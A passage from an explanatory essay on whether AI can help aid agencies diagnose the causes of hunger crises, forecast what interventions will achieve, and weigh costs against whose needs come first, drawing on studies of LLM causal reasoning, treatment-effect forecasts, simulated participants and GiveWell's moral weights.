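This is the same rate as if no village had a store. The calculation weights the roadside and remote risks equally because each type makes up half of the 200 villages. The misleading 18% comes from weighting the risks by each type's share of the villages that already have stores (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50).

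A forecaster can still use the stores to predict crises, because villages that have one are less likely to be in crisis, but a donor can't use that fact to decide whether to build more. An analyst could separate the effect of the stores from that of the roads by comparing roadside villages only with each other, and remote villages only with each other, if someone had recorded where the roads are. A randomised trial doesn't need that record, because chance decides which villages get a store.

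A response to a crisis can also be mistaken for its cause. Agencies send food to the hungriest places, so food aid and hunger appear together in raw data, and the aid can look as if it causes the hunger.

### What a forecasting model's "drivers" are

Builders of forecasting models often publish a ranking of the models' inputs by importance. A common method is to shuffle one input's values among districts and measure how much worse the forecasts become. A large drop in accuracy means the model relies on that input, but changing the input would not necessarily change how many people go hungry. Suppose villages with roads have less hunger and more grain stores because of the roads, and the grain stores themselves have no effect on hunger. If nobody had recorded the roads, grain stores could still rank as highly important.

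Balashankar and colleagues, whose model forecasts hunger from news articles, say its warnings can guide the response. Users can trace a warning back to a surge of articles about a topic such as pests or prices. The researchers suggest revising import plans or handing out food immediately if the cause is disrupted grain imports, and more irrigation if it is low rainfall.

Tracing a warning in this way shows why the model made its forecast, but may not show why people are hungry. Journalists would report soaring prices in all three districts, because a failed harvest and a blockade also make food scarce, so the model might attribute all three warnings to the same topic. Knowing the true cause would still not settle which remedy to use, since irrigation cannot revive a crop that has already died. In the team's South Sudanese example, articles about pests probably did point to a cause, because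 armyworms eat maize. But researchers know this from studying armyworms, and the model's accuracy adds little to that knowledge.

*Text Mining and Machine Learning Reveal Global Determinants of Food Insecurity* (Carneiro, Resce and colleagues, 2025) sorted FEWS NET's reports on more than two dozen countries by topic and found that market shocks were the main predictor of food insecurity worldwide. The word "determinants" implies causation, which this finding does not establish. Market shocks could be the best predictor even if a drought or a war set off every one of them, and in that case acting on markets alone might achieve little. FEWS NET's analysts may also write more about markets once they have concluded that an area is in trouble.

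Reports can also mislead about causes because their writers have interests of their own. Ulimwengu (2026), in *Large Language Models as Measurement Instruments in Applied Economics*, assembled 206 records from public documents about hunger in ten African countries and concluded that LLMs measure how a document describes hunger, which may differ from how hungry people are. Governments may understate a crisis, for example, while journalists may dwell on dramatic events. Descriptions of causes deserve the same suspicion, since a government that is blockading a district has a strong incentive to blame drought for the hunger there.

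Machefer and colleagues' study of 80 countries has "actionable drivers" and "causal machine learning" in its title. Causal machine learning goes beyond ranking inputs and usually estimates the effect of one input by comparing cases that are alike in the other recorded inputs, as an analyst would compare roadside villages only with each other. Such estimates depend on which inputs the researchers recorded. The inputs that Machefer and colleagues describe leave out aid, which can reduce the hunger that fighting causes, so an estimate of fighting's effect on hunger would be too low for a district that receives no aid.

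### Causal chains from old reports

FEWS NET is trying to make its analysts' causal reasoning explicit. Button describes plans to build causal graphs from the causal links that LLMs find in the network's old reports. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. If a report said that poor rains had ruined the pasture and forced herders to sell goats cheaply, an LLM could draw arrows from rain to pasture, from pasture to goat prices, and from goat prices to what a family can afford to eat.

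The graphs for the three districts would all include the price of food, but the arrow leading into it would come from the harvest in one, the wholesalers in another and the closed road in the third. An analyst could see where an intervention might break the chain, and which common causes a fair comparison would have to allow for.

A causal graph built from reports records what analysts believed. If for years they blamed drought when wholesalers were holding back grain, an LLM would copy the mistake, and thousands of reports would appear to confirm it. Analysts would have to test the important causal links against trials or carefully chosen comparisons.

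FEWS NET also plans to refine its databases of the assumptions behind its forecasts. These assumptions are easier to check. For example, analysts might assume that maize will stay below a certain price until the next harvest. If the price rises above that level, software can alert them to review their forecast and perhaps their diagnosis.

Such alerts would also be valuable to the IPC. Roelvink (2024), in *Developing a monitoring process for IPC Acute Food Insecurity analyses*, notes that IPC projections extend 3 to 12 months ahead and that their assumptions may stop holding before the next assessment. She asked 18 IPC experts in Malawi to express their assumptions as numerical thresholds for the drivers of hunger. The results were encouraging, but she concluded that much work remained to put the experts' knowledge into a form that software can use.

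### How well LLMs infer causes

High scores on older causal tests can be misleading. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 could complete well-known causal graphs almost perfectly after seeing part of them, which suggests that it had memorised them. Tests from 2026 mostly use real study data or simulated systems whose workings the models cannot look up.

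LLMs are already useful when researchers give them the data and a specific claim to check. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers, but not the original code or results. The agents largely recovered the published findings, though performance varied between models and papers.

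In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 published studies. Where it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion in 80% of studies and came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in 24% (a standard deviation measures how widely an outcome varies between people). Other researchers had already reanalysed 82 of the studies. Claude agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of these, compared with 83% for the researchers, and with the size of the original effect in 40%, compared with 28% for the researchers.

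Holtdirk and colleagues point out that this comparison was unfair. The human analysts could choose their own defensible approach, while the LLM had the published paper and instructions to test its main claim. An analysis can also agree with a published result without being right, because the published result may be wrong.

LLMs do worse when they must design the comparison themselves. In *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026), GPT-5.3 answered 174 causal questions about data from published papers and textbooks. It picked the right general strategy, such as comparing a treated group's change over time with an untreated group's, for 81% of the questions, but specified the whole design correctly for only 38%. Its most common error, made in 42 cases, was leaving out a necessary control variable. In a question about gender quotas in parliament and health spending, it included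 no controls, although the reference answer required several earlier characteristics of each country.

The 38% makes the model look worse than it was. The model gave the effect the wrong technical name in 28 cases, and 24 more errors came from a single textbook dataset whose study it mistook for a randomised trial. Its estimates were often close to the reference, with a median error of 13.5%, and it reported a clear effect in the wrong direction for only about 1% of questions.

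In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to plan studies of real policies without giving them a dataset or a causal graph. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 for how well its plans matched those in 744 published papers. A plan that differs from the published one can also be valid, so this score too probably understates the model's ability.

An LLM's analysis can be wrong even when its code runs without error. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) examined 426 LLM analyses whose code ran, and 15.5% failed a check against a reference estimate, even though the check tolerated errors of up to 50%. The strongest models rarely failed once their code ran. In an early trial, models from two companies returned the same wrong answer, 5.075 instead of 1.428, so an agency can't rely on a second LLM to catch the first one's mistakes.

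Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the design matters. When nine models worked from their own designs, they recovered both the effect and its margin of uncertainty in 15% of attempts. When they were given the correct design and instructions for carrying it out, they succeeded in 51.5%. An expert who specifies the design can therefore improve the results a great deal, but someone still has to check them because the models failed in almost half of attempts even with this help.

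The hardest tests, which are also the closest to diagnosing a crisis, require an LLM to decide what to investigate. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulated systems, such as greenhouses and hospital wards, whose output had fallen for a hidden reason. The LLM could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before it recommended a fix and explained the cause. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. In a separate set of tasks that specified the causal question, the best models answered almost perfectly.

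No model fixed more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes, because the models rarely recommended a remedy for both. A district can easily have a failed harvest and a blockade at once, and an agency that addressed only one would leave people hungry. Part of the weakness came from the test itself, which normally let the models see only their latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its success rate rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run.

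*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in 13 models. In its simpler simulations, 94% of traceable errors arose while the models were designing experiments, before they had made any comparison that could identify the effect. When given data from well-controlled experiments, a mid-range model found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases.

These simulations were harder than aid work in one way, because their designers deliberately made background knowledge useless. An LLM diagnosing a real district can draw on what people know about droughts and markets. But the simulations were easier in another way, because the models could experiment freely. An aid agency can't close and reopen a road 15 times to see what happens, so it has to reason from what happened elsewhere.

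LLMs often rely too heavily on evidence from other settings. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models a finding from one economic study and asked for the direction of a comparable effect in another setting. The models were right 75% of the time on average, but only 44% when the two studies' results differed. Without the first finding, they scored 56% on those same cases, so relevant evidence made them less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81%, far above the average. Three economists who answered a small sample scored 47% when the results differed, while the commercial models averaged 36% on the same questions.

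This error would be harmful in aid. An LLM that had read about cash aid raising prices in one country might have advised against it in Malawi, where it had almost no effect on prices.

### How much local knowledge an agency can write down

FEWS NET argues that AI needs people who know the place. Inbal Becker-Reshef, who heads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, told Button that "every geography, conflict, livelihood has a local context to it". Button gives the example of a model trained in the Horn of Africa, where many families herd animals and drought is a frequent threat. Such a model could not be expected to work in parts of Latin America where people depend on coffee or mining wages.

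That is a strong objection to moving a machine-learning model from one region to another. It is weaker against an LLM, which can read a description of how people in a district live. Cattle sheltering under trees at noon spoiled FEWS NET's count, but someone could record that habit in one line of a database. Every later analysis could then use it, even after the person who knew it has left.

When Lee and colleagues added a written description of the setting to their questions, the models' average accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. Tripling the length of the descriptions added less than one percentage point, so an agency would gain more from finding the few facts that matter than from giving the models every report it has.

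Some of those facts will not be in any report. A trader who has known an aid worker for years may tell her that three wholesalers are holding back grain, but not tell a stranger with a questionnaire. Control of a road can change within a day, so a report may already be out of date. People may also refuse to have something written down because it could get them killed. Becker-Reshef points out that a new model cannot immediately have trusted relationships with governments and aid organisations. Without those relationships, much of this information would never reach an analyst, whether human or AI.

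Local people are therefore essential sources of information. It is less clear that they must also diagnose the cause, because experienced people can disagree, as aid staff did about the dangers of cash aid in Maxwell and colleagues' study.

An agency could find out how much its staff's judgement adds by having an LLM diagnose the cause of a crisis in a district, then asking staff what the LLM got wrong and how they know. If they name a fact, the agency can record it, when that is safe, and run the analysis again. If they are sure but can't say why, they may be relying on long experience or on habit. The agency will have to compare their diagnoses with what later happens to find out which.

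## Predicting what an intervention will achieve

A diagnosis narrows the choice of response but does not settle it. Once an agency has traced hunger in a district to a failed harvest, it might give families cash, pay them to repair irrigation channels or subsidise seed for the next season. To choose, it must predict how much each option would change outcomes such as hunger, compared with what would happen without it. Economists call this change the treatment effect.

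Experts usually predict an intervention's effects informally, and until recently hardly anyone checked their predictions. LLMs can now make these predictions too. The best models predict the results of ordinary trials with small errors, but those errors are large enough that a model could rank two similarly promising options in the wrong order. None of the trials tested emergency relief.

### How well people predict

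On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers describe a study before releasing its results and invite others to predict them. The studies have included cash grants for small business owners in Iraq, psychological support for mothers in Nigeria and teacher training in El Salvador. A typical prediction survey takes 5 to 20 minutes.

In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed the first 100 projects on the platform, which they help to run. More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts for these projects, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts. In earlier work on a single experiment, published in 2018, DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academics to predict how 18 treatments would affect how hard nearly 10,000 people worked on an online task.

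Forecasters overestimated the interventions' effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite informative, because the interventions they expected to do more generally did do more. If forecasters exaggerate every effect equally, a funder can still rank new programmes correctly. But it may choose wrongly between a new programme and one whose effect it already knows. Suppose trials have shown that cash improves diets by 0.15 standard deviations (SD), and staff predict 0.20 SD for a new farming scheme that will really achieve 0.10. The funder would drop cash for the farming scheme, even though cash improves diets more.

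Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field did not improve accuracy. Forecasters who were more confident were less accurate. These findings cast doubt on the staff discussions in which agencies in Maxwell and colleagues' study chose their responses, because the most confident person in such a meeting may well persuade the others.

However, experts in a field of research may know little about the district where a programme will run. An economist who has published ten papers on cash transfers may never have heard of the three wholesalers who control the local grain trade. DellaVigna and Vivalt did not measure what local knowledge adds to a forecast, and it is the kind of knowledge that aid agencies are most reluctant to give up.

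They did find that some people forecast well across studies, and that a panel of motivated repeat forecasters beat the rest. They recommend giving those people's forecasts more weight and shrinking all forecasts towards more realistic values. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform, averaging the forecasts of even a small crowd helps. An agency could do all this with its own staff by asking five people separately for a numerical forecast before each programme begins, recording the forecasts and comparing them with the results. An LLM ought to beat that procedure, as well as the unrecorded guesses that agencies rely on now.

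### Testing LLMs on results they have not seen

An LLM that predicts the result of a published trial may be reproducing it from its training data. Vivalt (2026) avoided this problem in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* by using pre-registrations, the public plans in which researchers commit to an analysis in advance. A plan describes the intervention, the people who will receive it and the outcomes the team will measure, but it normally contains no results.

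Vivalt searched two public registries for studies whose results first appeared in 2026 and found 100 candidates. Vivalt then excluded any paper if even some of its findings had come out earlier, such as in a seminar abstract, slides or a press report. This left 39 papers, all but two of them randomised. Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the studies' plans, and GPT-6 Astra checked them. Neither model saw the finished papers at this stage. Each question had to specify an intervention, an outcome, a population and a numerical scale. One question was how much a set of pricing schemes would change the probability that a visitor to an online shop bought something.

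This produced 14,103 questions, but most had no matching result in the paper, because researchers rarely report everything their plan allows. After checks on how closely each question matched a reported result, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The models gave an expected effect and a range for each question, without access to the internet or any other tool. Vivalt converted the effects to standard deviations so that effects on test scores, incomes and opinions could be compared on one scale.

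Each model answered questions only about papers released after its developer's stated knowledge cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, the cutoff was 30 April 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. The models were also asked to report any results they recognised. They reported none from the 39 papers but did report some from papers Vivalt had already excluded, so the check can detect when a model has seen the answer.

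GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations (SD). If households' monthly food spending has a standard deviation of $30, that is an error of about $1.60. The model's average error was larger, at 0.098 SD, because a minority of its predictions were far off.

Vivalt's main measure, the mean squared error, gives those bad misses more weight. It squares each error before averaging, so one error of 0.30 SD counts as much as 36 errors of 0.05 SD. These are the scores on the papers released from May 2026 onwards:

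| Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean squared error without trial noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

The right-hand column corrects for chance error in the trial results, since even a perfect forecast of the true effect would differ slightly from the published figure. Vivalt could make this correction for 538 of the questions.

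The bottom two rows are the benchmarks. One predicts that every effect equals the average effect in the other papers, and the other predicts that every effect is zero. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.035 and 0.040 for the benchmarks. Beating them is a modest achievement, since neither uses any information about the intervention. But the models still beat them when Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best, where leaked results would most likely be.

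Most of the 862 questions came from two studies, one of newspaper subscriptions in Brazil (319 questions) and one of how nursing homes select residents (275). The plans for both studies included pilot findings, which gave the models an advantage. Vivalt gave every paper equal weight, so neither study dominates the mean squared error. Without the papers that had pilot findings, GPT-6 Astra's error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 when the average of the other papers was used as the prediction.

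A development funder can do better than these two rules by averaging the earlier trials of the same intervention. Vivalt tested that approach on an older collection of development studies, covering 47 pairings of an intervention with an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. Predicting each study's result from the others gave a median error of 0.093 SD and a mean squared error of 0.095, which is more than four times GPT-6 Astra's.

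Most of that gap reflects the larger effects in the older studies, which left more room for error. When Vivalt scaled those effects down to match the new papers, the mean squared error fell to 0.035. GPT-6 Astra's error was still 40% lower, but with only 21 papers the difference could be due to chance. In the larger set of papers released from February onwards, four of the five models beat the scaled average by a statistically significant margin. So LLMs probably forecast at least as well as a simple average of past trials. They can also forecast the effects of untried interventions, for which no such average exists.

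The paper does not compare LLMs with experts on the same questions. Vivalt notes that where no trial exists, AI forecasts only need to be better than human ones, and describes human beliefs as less well informed and biased. That is plausible given how people did on the prediction platform, but those forecasts were about other studies. A direct test would cost little to run, because researchers already post their studies on the platform before releasing results, and an LLM could answer the same surveys as the human panel.

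### What the ranges add

The models also gave a 10th-to-90th percentile range for each effect, which should contain 80% of results if a model is well calibrated. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of results. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, and its ranges contained only 65.3%. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a range's width gave some indication of how reliable the prediction was. On the prediction platform, however, people's more confident predictions tended to be less accurate.

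A funder could use the ranges to decide which intervention to trial. If an LLM gives a narrow range for cash grants and a wide one for a new kind of crop insurance, the funder would learn more from a trial of the insurance. Vivalt suggests concentrating research where forecasts are uncertain and where resolving the uncertainty could change a decision.

The ranges can also change which programme looks best. Suppose an LLM predicts that cash will improve diets by 0.10 SD (range 0.05 to 0.15) and crop insurance by 0.08 SD (range −0.05 to 0.25). A funder who wants the highest expected effect picks cash, while one who can accept several failures in the hope of one big success ranks by the top of the range and picks insurance. When Vivalt ranked all the questions by the 90th percentile instead of the mean, between 21.2% and 39.6% of the top tenth changed, depending on the model.

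Which ranking to use depends on how much risk the funder will accept, and an agency feeding people in a famine should accept much less than a foundation with a portfolio of pilots. Ranking by the top of the range can also mislead, because small trials produce erratic results. If an intervention is likely to be tested in a small trial, a model will predict a wider range for it, which raises the top of the range even if the intervention itself is predictable.

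### How often the higher forecast is the better option

Average errors are hard to relate to a decision. For the foundation with $10 million to spend in a peaceful rural district, an LLM might forecast that cash grants will raise a measure of living standards by 0.15 SD and a livestock programme by 0.10 SD. To choose between them, the foundation needs to know how likely it is that cash is really better, which is hard to work out from an average error.

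The answer needs some assumptions. Suppose that each forecast's error follows a normal distribution centred on zero, that the two errors are independent, and that each has GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error of 0.0213. Then the gap between the two forecasts has a typical error of

√(0.0213 + 0.0213) = 0.206 SD

and the probability that the ranking is right is

Φ(0.05 ÷ 0.206) = Φ(0.24) ≈ 0.60

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The foundation would choose correctly about 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. If the forecasts were 0.20 SD apart, it would be right about 83% of the time. To be 90% sure, it would need a gap of about 0.26 SD, which is larger than the typical effect in the trials.

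The 60% figure is only an illustration. A few large misses account for much of the mean squared error, so real errors do not follow a normal distribution. If they did, with GPT-6 Astra's median error of 0.053 SD, the ranking would be right about 67% of the time. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. An LLM that overrates the local charity's ability to run programmes will overrate both options, and the mistake will cancel out in the comparison, which would make the ranking more reliable. The calculation also counts noise in the trials as forecasting error and uses an average from studies that mostly have little to do with aid.

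With an edge of this size, a donor that makes a hundred such choices a year could expect to get about ten more right than it would by chance. A small charity that chooses once in five years would hardly notice the edge, and might reasonably prefer whichever programme its staff run well.

### Simulated people

Researchers can also forecast an effect by asking an LLM to answer as the participants would, rather than asking it for the effect directly. The model answers, for example, as a 34-year-old teacher who has received a message, then as one who has not, and so on through a sample. The predicted effect is the difference between the average answers with and without the message.

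In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The 2026 *Nature* version, with Ashokkumar as first author, covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and found GPT-4 about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Correlations remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before the model's training data ended. In a second set of 15 very large studies, correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

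GPT-4 also exaggerated the effects, as people do. A high correlation can hide this, because predictions that were all exactly double the true effects would still have a correlation of 1. So the study is better evidence that LLMs can rank treatments than that they can estimate how much good a treatment would do.

A test published in December 2026 had much worse results. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, simulated two field trials of ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, researchers had offered some people 200 kronor and sent others various messages. In rural Ghana, whole villages had received a small cash incentive, a larger one or a health message. Administrative records showed who was vaccinated, so the trials measured behaviour rather than opinions given in a survey.

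The team used GPT-4o as released and four smaller models whose weights anyone can download. They also fine-tuned the smaller models, training them further on selected data. One set of data came from eight related vaccination experiments and six surveys, and another came from a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's participants. The team then checked the predictions against people whose outcomes the models had not seen.

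The simulations were unreliable without the pilot. Some of the released models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. In the part of the Swedish trial that the team held back, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points, but the four models trained on related studies estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. This is discouraging for agencies that hope to learn from similar programmes elsewhere.

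After training on the pilot, the models predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones, but they did so mostly by copying the pilot. By chance, the payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points in the pilot, and the models trained on the pilot alone predicted an effect of between 1.6 and 2.8 points. In Ghana, the pilot had only ten or eleven villages for each treatment and exaggerated the effect of the smaller cash incentive, which was 22.4 points in the pilot and 13.3 in the remaining villages. The models linked that effect to the names of the pilot villages rather than to the cash, and predicted an effect of between 1.8 and 6.6 points in other villages.

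In both countries, the errors of the pilot-trained models were no larger than chance variation in the trials could produce. The same was true of a forecast that nothing would work, which makes the result less encouraging. The Ghanaian trial in particular was too noisy to distinguish a model that could predict the effects of the incentives from one that had learned nothing about them. After training on the related studies, Qwen3 32B came within about one point of the Ghanaian results, but its developer had trained it after the trial was published, so its original training data may have included those results.

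Batistoni and colleagues also found that a model can predict individuals' behaviour well and still mispredict the effect of an intervention. In Sweden, where the questionnaire asked about attitudes to vaccines, the pilot-trained models predicted fairly well who would be vaccinated but missed the effect of the payment. An ordinary regression on four of the attitude questions predicted who would be vaccinated almost as well.

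*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found the same gap in an experiment on climate attitudes. LLMs predicted people's answers about as accurately as two standard statistical methods did, but models that looked equally realistic could differ greatly in how well they estimated the treatments' effects. Those estimates got worse when the researchers chose the instructions for the LLMs that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no treatment. An agency would be tempted to choose instructions the same way, because before a programme starts it has data only on people who have not received it.

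### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the method. Vivalt's models were given a full trial plan and estimated the effect directly, so their estimates could reflect the fact that cash incentives of this sort usually change behaviour by a few percentage points. A simulation has to estimate two rates accurately, one for people who were paid and one for everyone else, and subtract the second from the first. If the first rate is 10 points too high and the second is correct, the simulation will estimate a 5-point effect as 15 points.

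That cannot be the whole explanation, because Hewitt and colleagues' simulations did well. But their participants were Americans who read a text and answered questions about it straight away, and an LLM has read much of what Americans write. Predicting whether people in rural Ghana will walk to a clinic is a different task. Hewitt and colleagues also measured accuracy across hundreds of effects, whereas Batistoni and colleagues asked whether a simulation could be trusted for one particular trial. A method can sort strong treatments from weak ones across many studies and still fail to predict the effect of the one programme an agency is about to fund.

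The vaccination study also used GPT-4o and downloadable models, which are much weaker than GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model might have done better, although newer models would also be more likely to have read about both trials. The study is therefore good evidence against replacing a trial with simulated villagers, but weak evidence against asking a current LLM for a direct forecast. An agency that wants a numerical forecast should ask an LLM for it directly instead of simulating villagers.

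### Trials that look like aid, and programmes that don't look like trials

Judging by their titles, only four of the 21 papers behind GPT-6 Astra's score come close to anything an aid agency would fund: studies of savings and health behaviour in Kenya, water saving in India, AI-supported mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone, and the effect of income on risky sexual behaviour. These four supply 25 of the 862 questions. The other 17 cover subjects such as patent drafting, property-tax appeals and attitudes to breaking up large firms. None of the 36 papers in the full sample tests food aid or emergency relief.

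LLMs may do worse in the places where aid agencies work. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of 319 field experiments, but its accuracy was uneven and dropped for studies in non-Western settings. Some of its correct answers may have come from memory, since the experiments were already published. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), an LLM predicting which people in a trial would reoffend reasonably relied on the general link between past and future offending, but that link did not hold among those people. An LLM forecasting the effect of cash in a blockaded town could make the same kind of mistake, because most of the trials in its training data took place where shops were open.

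Good documentation also makes the forecasts look more accurate than they would be for less well-documented programmes. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer. A trial plan may specify the size of the grant, the date of each payment, the survey questions and the number of households. An emergency proposal may run to a few pages, and the programme may change within a week if a road closes. Agencies could narrow this gap by writing fuller descriptions, which LLMs could help them draft, but they can't know in advance when an armed group will let a convoy through.

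Even perfect forecasts would be limited by the list of options that people give the model. In all of these studies, people had already designed the interventions and decided what to measure. Researchers do not usually run expensive trials of ideas they expect to fail, so the models were choosing among programmes that had already been well scrutinised. The options on an aid agency's list may be much worse. If a food agency asks an LLM to compare three versions of food aid, the model can identify the best one, but the families may have needed cash instead. The list also determines which outcomes the model forecasts, and deciding whether a gain in diet is worth more than an equal gain in schooling is a separate problem.

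### Catching up with the best forecasters

Newer models forecast better in Vivalt's results. On the same 21 papers, the mean squared error fell by almost a quarter between GPT-5.1 and the next group of models, but only slightly after that. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest error of the six, though its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is small. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the trials, which no forecaster could remove.

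Progress in forecasting world events has been more dramatic. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have shown exceptional accuracy in predicting such events. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI was about a year behind and would catch up around November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

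Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they can update their answers. AI systems may also copy prediction markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an obvious interest, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the problem with the 2024 baseline and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

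In a competition on the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI systems in the same season, so the human baseline is not out of date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily produce. Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every individual AI system. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Together, the two tests put the best AI systems roughly level with the best human forecasters and well above the typical aid official, whose forecasts have never been scored.

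This parity does not carry over automatically to choosing interventions. A forecast that maize will pass a certain price by June can be checked in June. The effect of a cash programme is harder to check because it depends on what would have happened without the programme, which nobody can observe. The data are also thinner. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters consider AI highly skilled on data-rich questions, such as those about weather and finance, but weaker on geopolitical questions where data are sparse and context matters. A hunger crisis in a war zone is closer to the geopolitical questions.

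Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of this point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. A forecast of a stated effect can be verified, since a trial eventually measures that effect, but deciding which responses deserve a forecast is open-ended. The argument fits Chen and colleagues' finding that LLMs struggled to decide what to investigate in simulated breakdowns.

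The gap is not a fixed limit, and an agency can ask an LLM to propose responses as well as rank them. The LLM might well suggest one that a food agency would never have considered. Finding out whether the suggestion was good is harder, because the agency will usually carry out only one response and won't see what the others would have achieved.

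## Weighing cost against whose needs come first

Even with an accurate forecast of what each intervention would achieve, a funder has to work out how many people each would reach, what it would cost, and how much weight to give a benefit to one group relative to a benefit to another. AI can help with the calculations and with checking the evidence behind them, but the weighting is a value judgement, which the funder would still have to make even with more data.

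### From an effect to a choice

The basic calculation is short:

value per dollar = effect per person × people reached × weight ÷ cost

The weight is how much a unit of benefit to one group counts compared with the same unit to another group. A weight of 1 means that the benefit counts equally for both groups.

Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes, which cost the same. Programme A works in a market town and gives 10,000 people one unit of benefit each. Programme B works in remote villages, where delivery is expensive, and reaches only 4,000 people. They are poorer, and each of them gains 1.5 units. Without weights, A produces 10,000 units and B produces 6,000. If each unit in the villages counts w times as much as a unit in the town, B is the better choice when

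6,000 × w > 10,000, so w > 1.67

Data can settle most of what goes into this comparison. Accounts show what each programme costs, a survey can check how many people it reaches, and a trial or a forecast can estimate the effect. A new estimate of B's effect changes the weight that B needs:

| Gain per person in B | Total units from B | B wins if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4,000 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 | 6,000 | 1.67 |
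| 2.0 | 8,000 | 1.25 |
| 2.5 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

The table doesn't show what w should be, but the funder's board may not need to agree on an exact figure. If its members favour weights between 1 and 1.5, and they trust the estimate of 1.5 units, they should all choose A. Software can find the break-even weight for every pair of programmes on a list, so the board would need to argue about values only where the choice of weight changes the result.

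The choice of unit can also introduce a weight without anyone noticing. Suppose a unit is $100 of extra spending a year, and the villagers live on half as much as the townspeople. The same $100 is then twice as large a share of what a villager has. A funder that measures gains in dollars will choose A, but one that measures them as a percentage of current spending has in effect set w at 2 and will choose B.

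### Where the weights come from

Most funders never write their weights down. GiveWell, a US organisation that researches charities and directs donations to them, publishes its own. It assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year, 84 to saving a newborn's life and 134 to saving a five-year-old's. The value of saving a life stays at its peak up to the age of nine and then falls gradually, to as little as 12.

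The choice of weights can change which programme gets funded. Suppose that, for the same cost, a malaria programme would save 20 five-year-olds and a cash programme would double the consumption of 2,400 people for a year. With GiveWell's weights, the malaria programme scores 20 × 134 = 2,680 and the cash programme scores 2,400. If the weight on a child's life were 100 instead, the malaria programme would score 2,000 and rank below the cash programme. The two programmes tie at a weight of 120, and no trial of bed nets or cash could show whether the right weight is above or below that.

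GiveWell at one point set its weights by asking all its staff to propose them and combining the results. It then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey poor people about their preferences. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*, the survey covered 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. They valued preventing a death more highly, relative to extra income, than GiveWell's staff had, and GiveWell moved to a basic ratio of 100 to 1.

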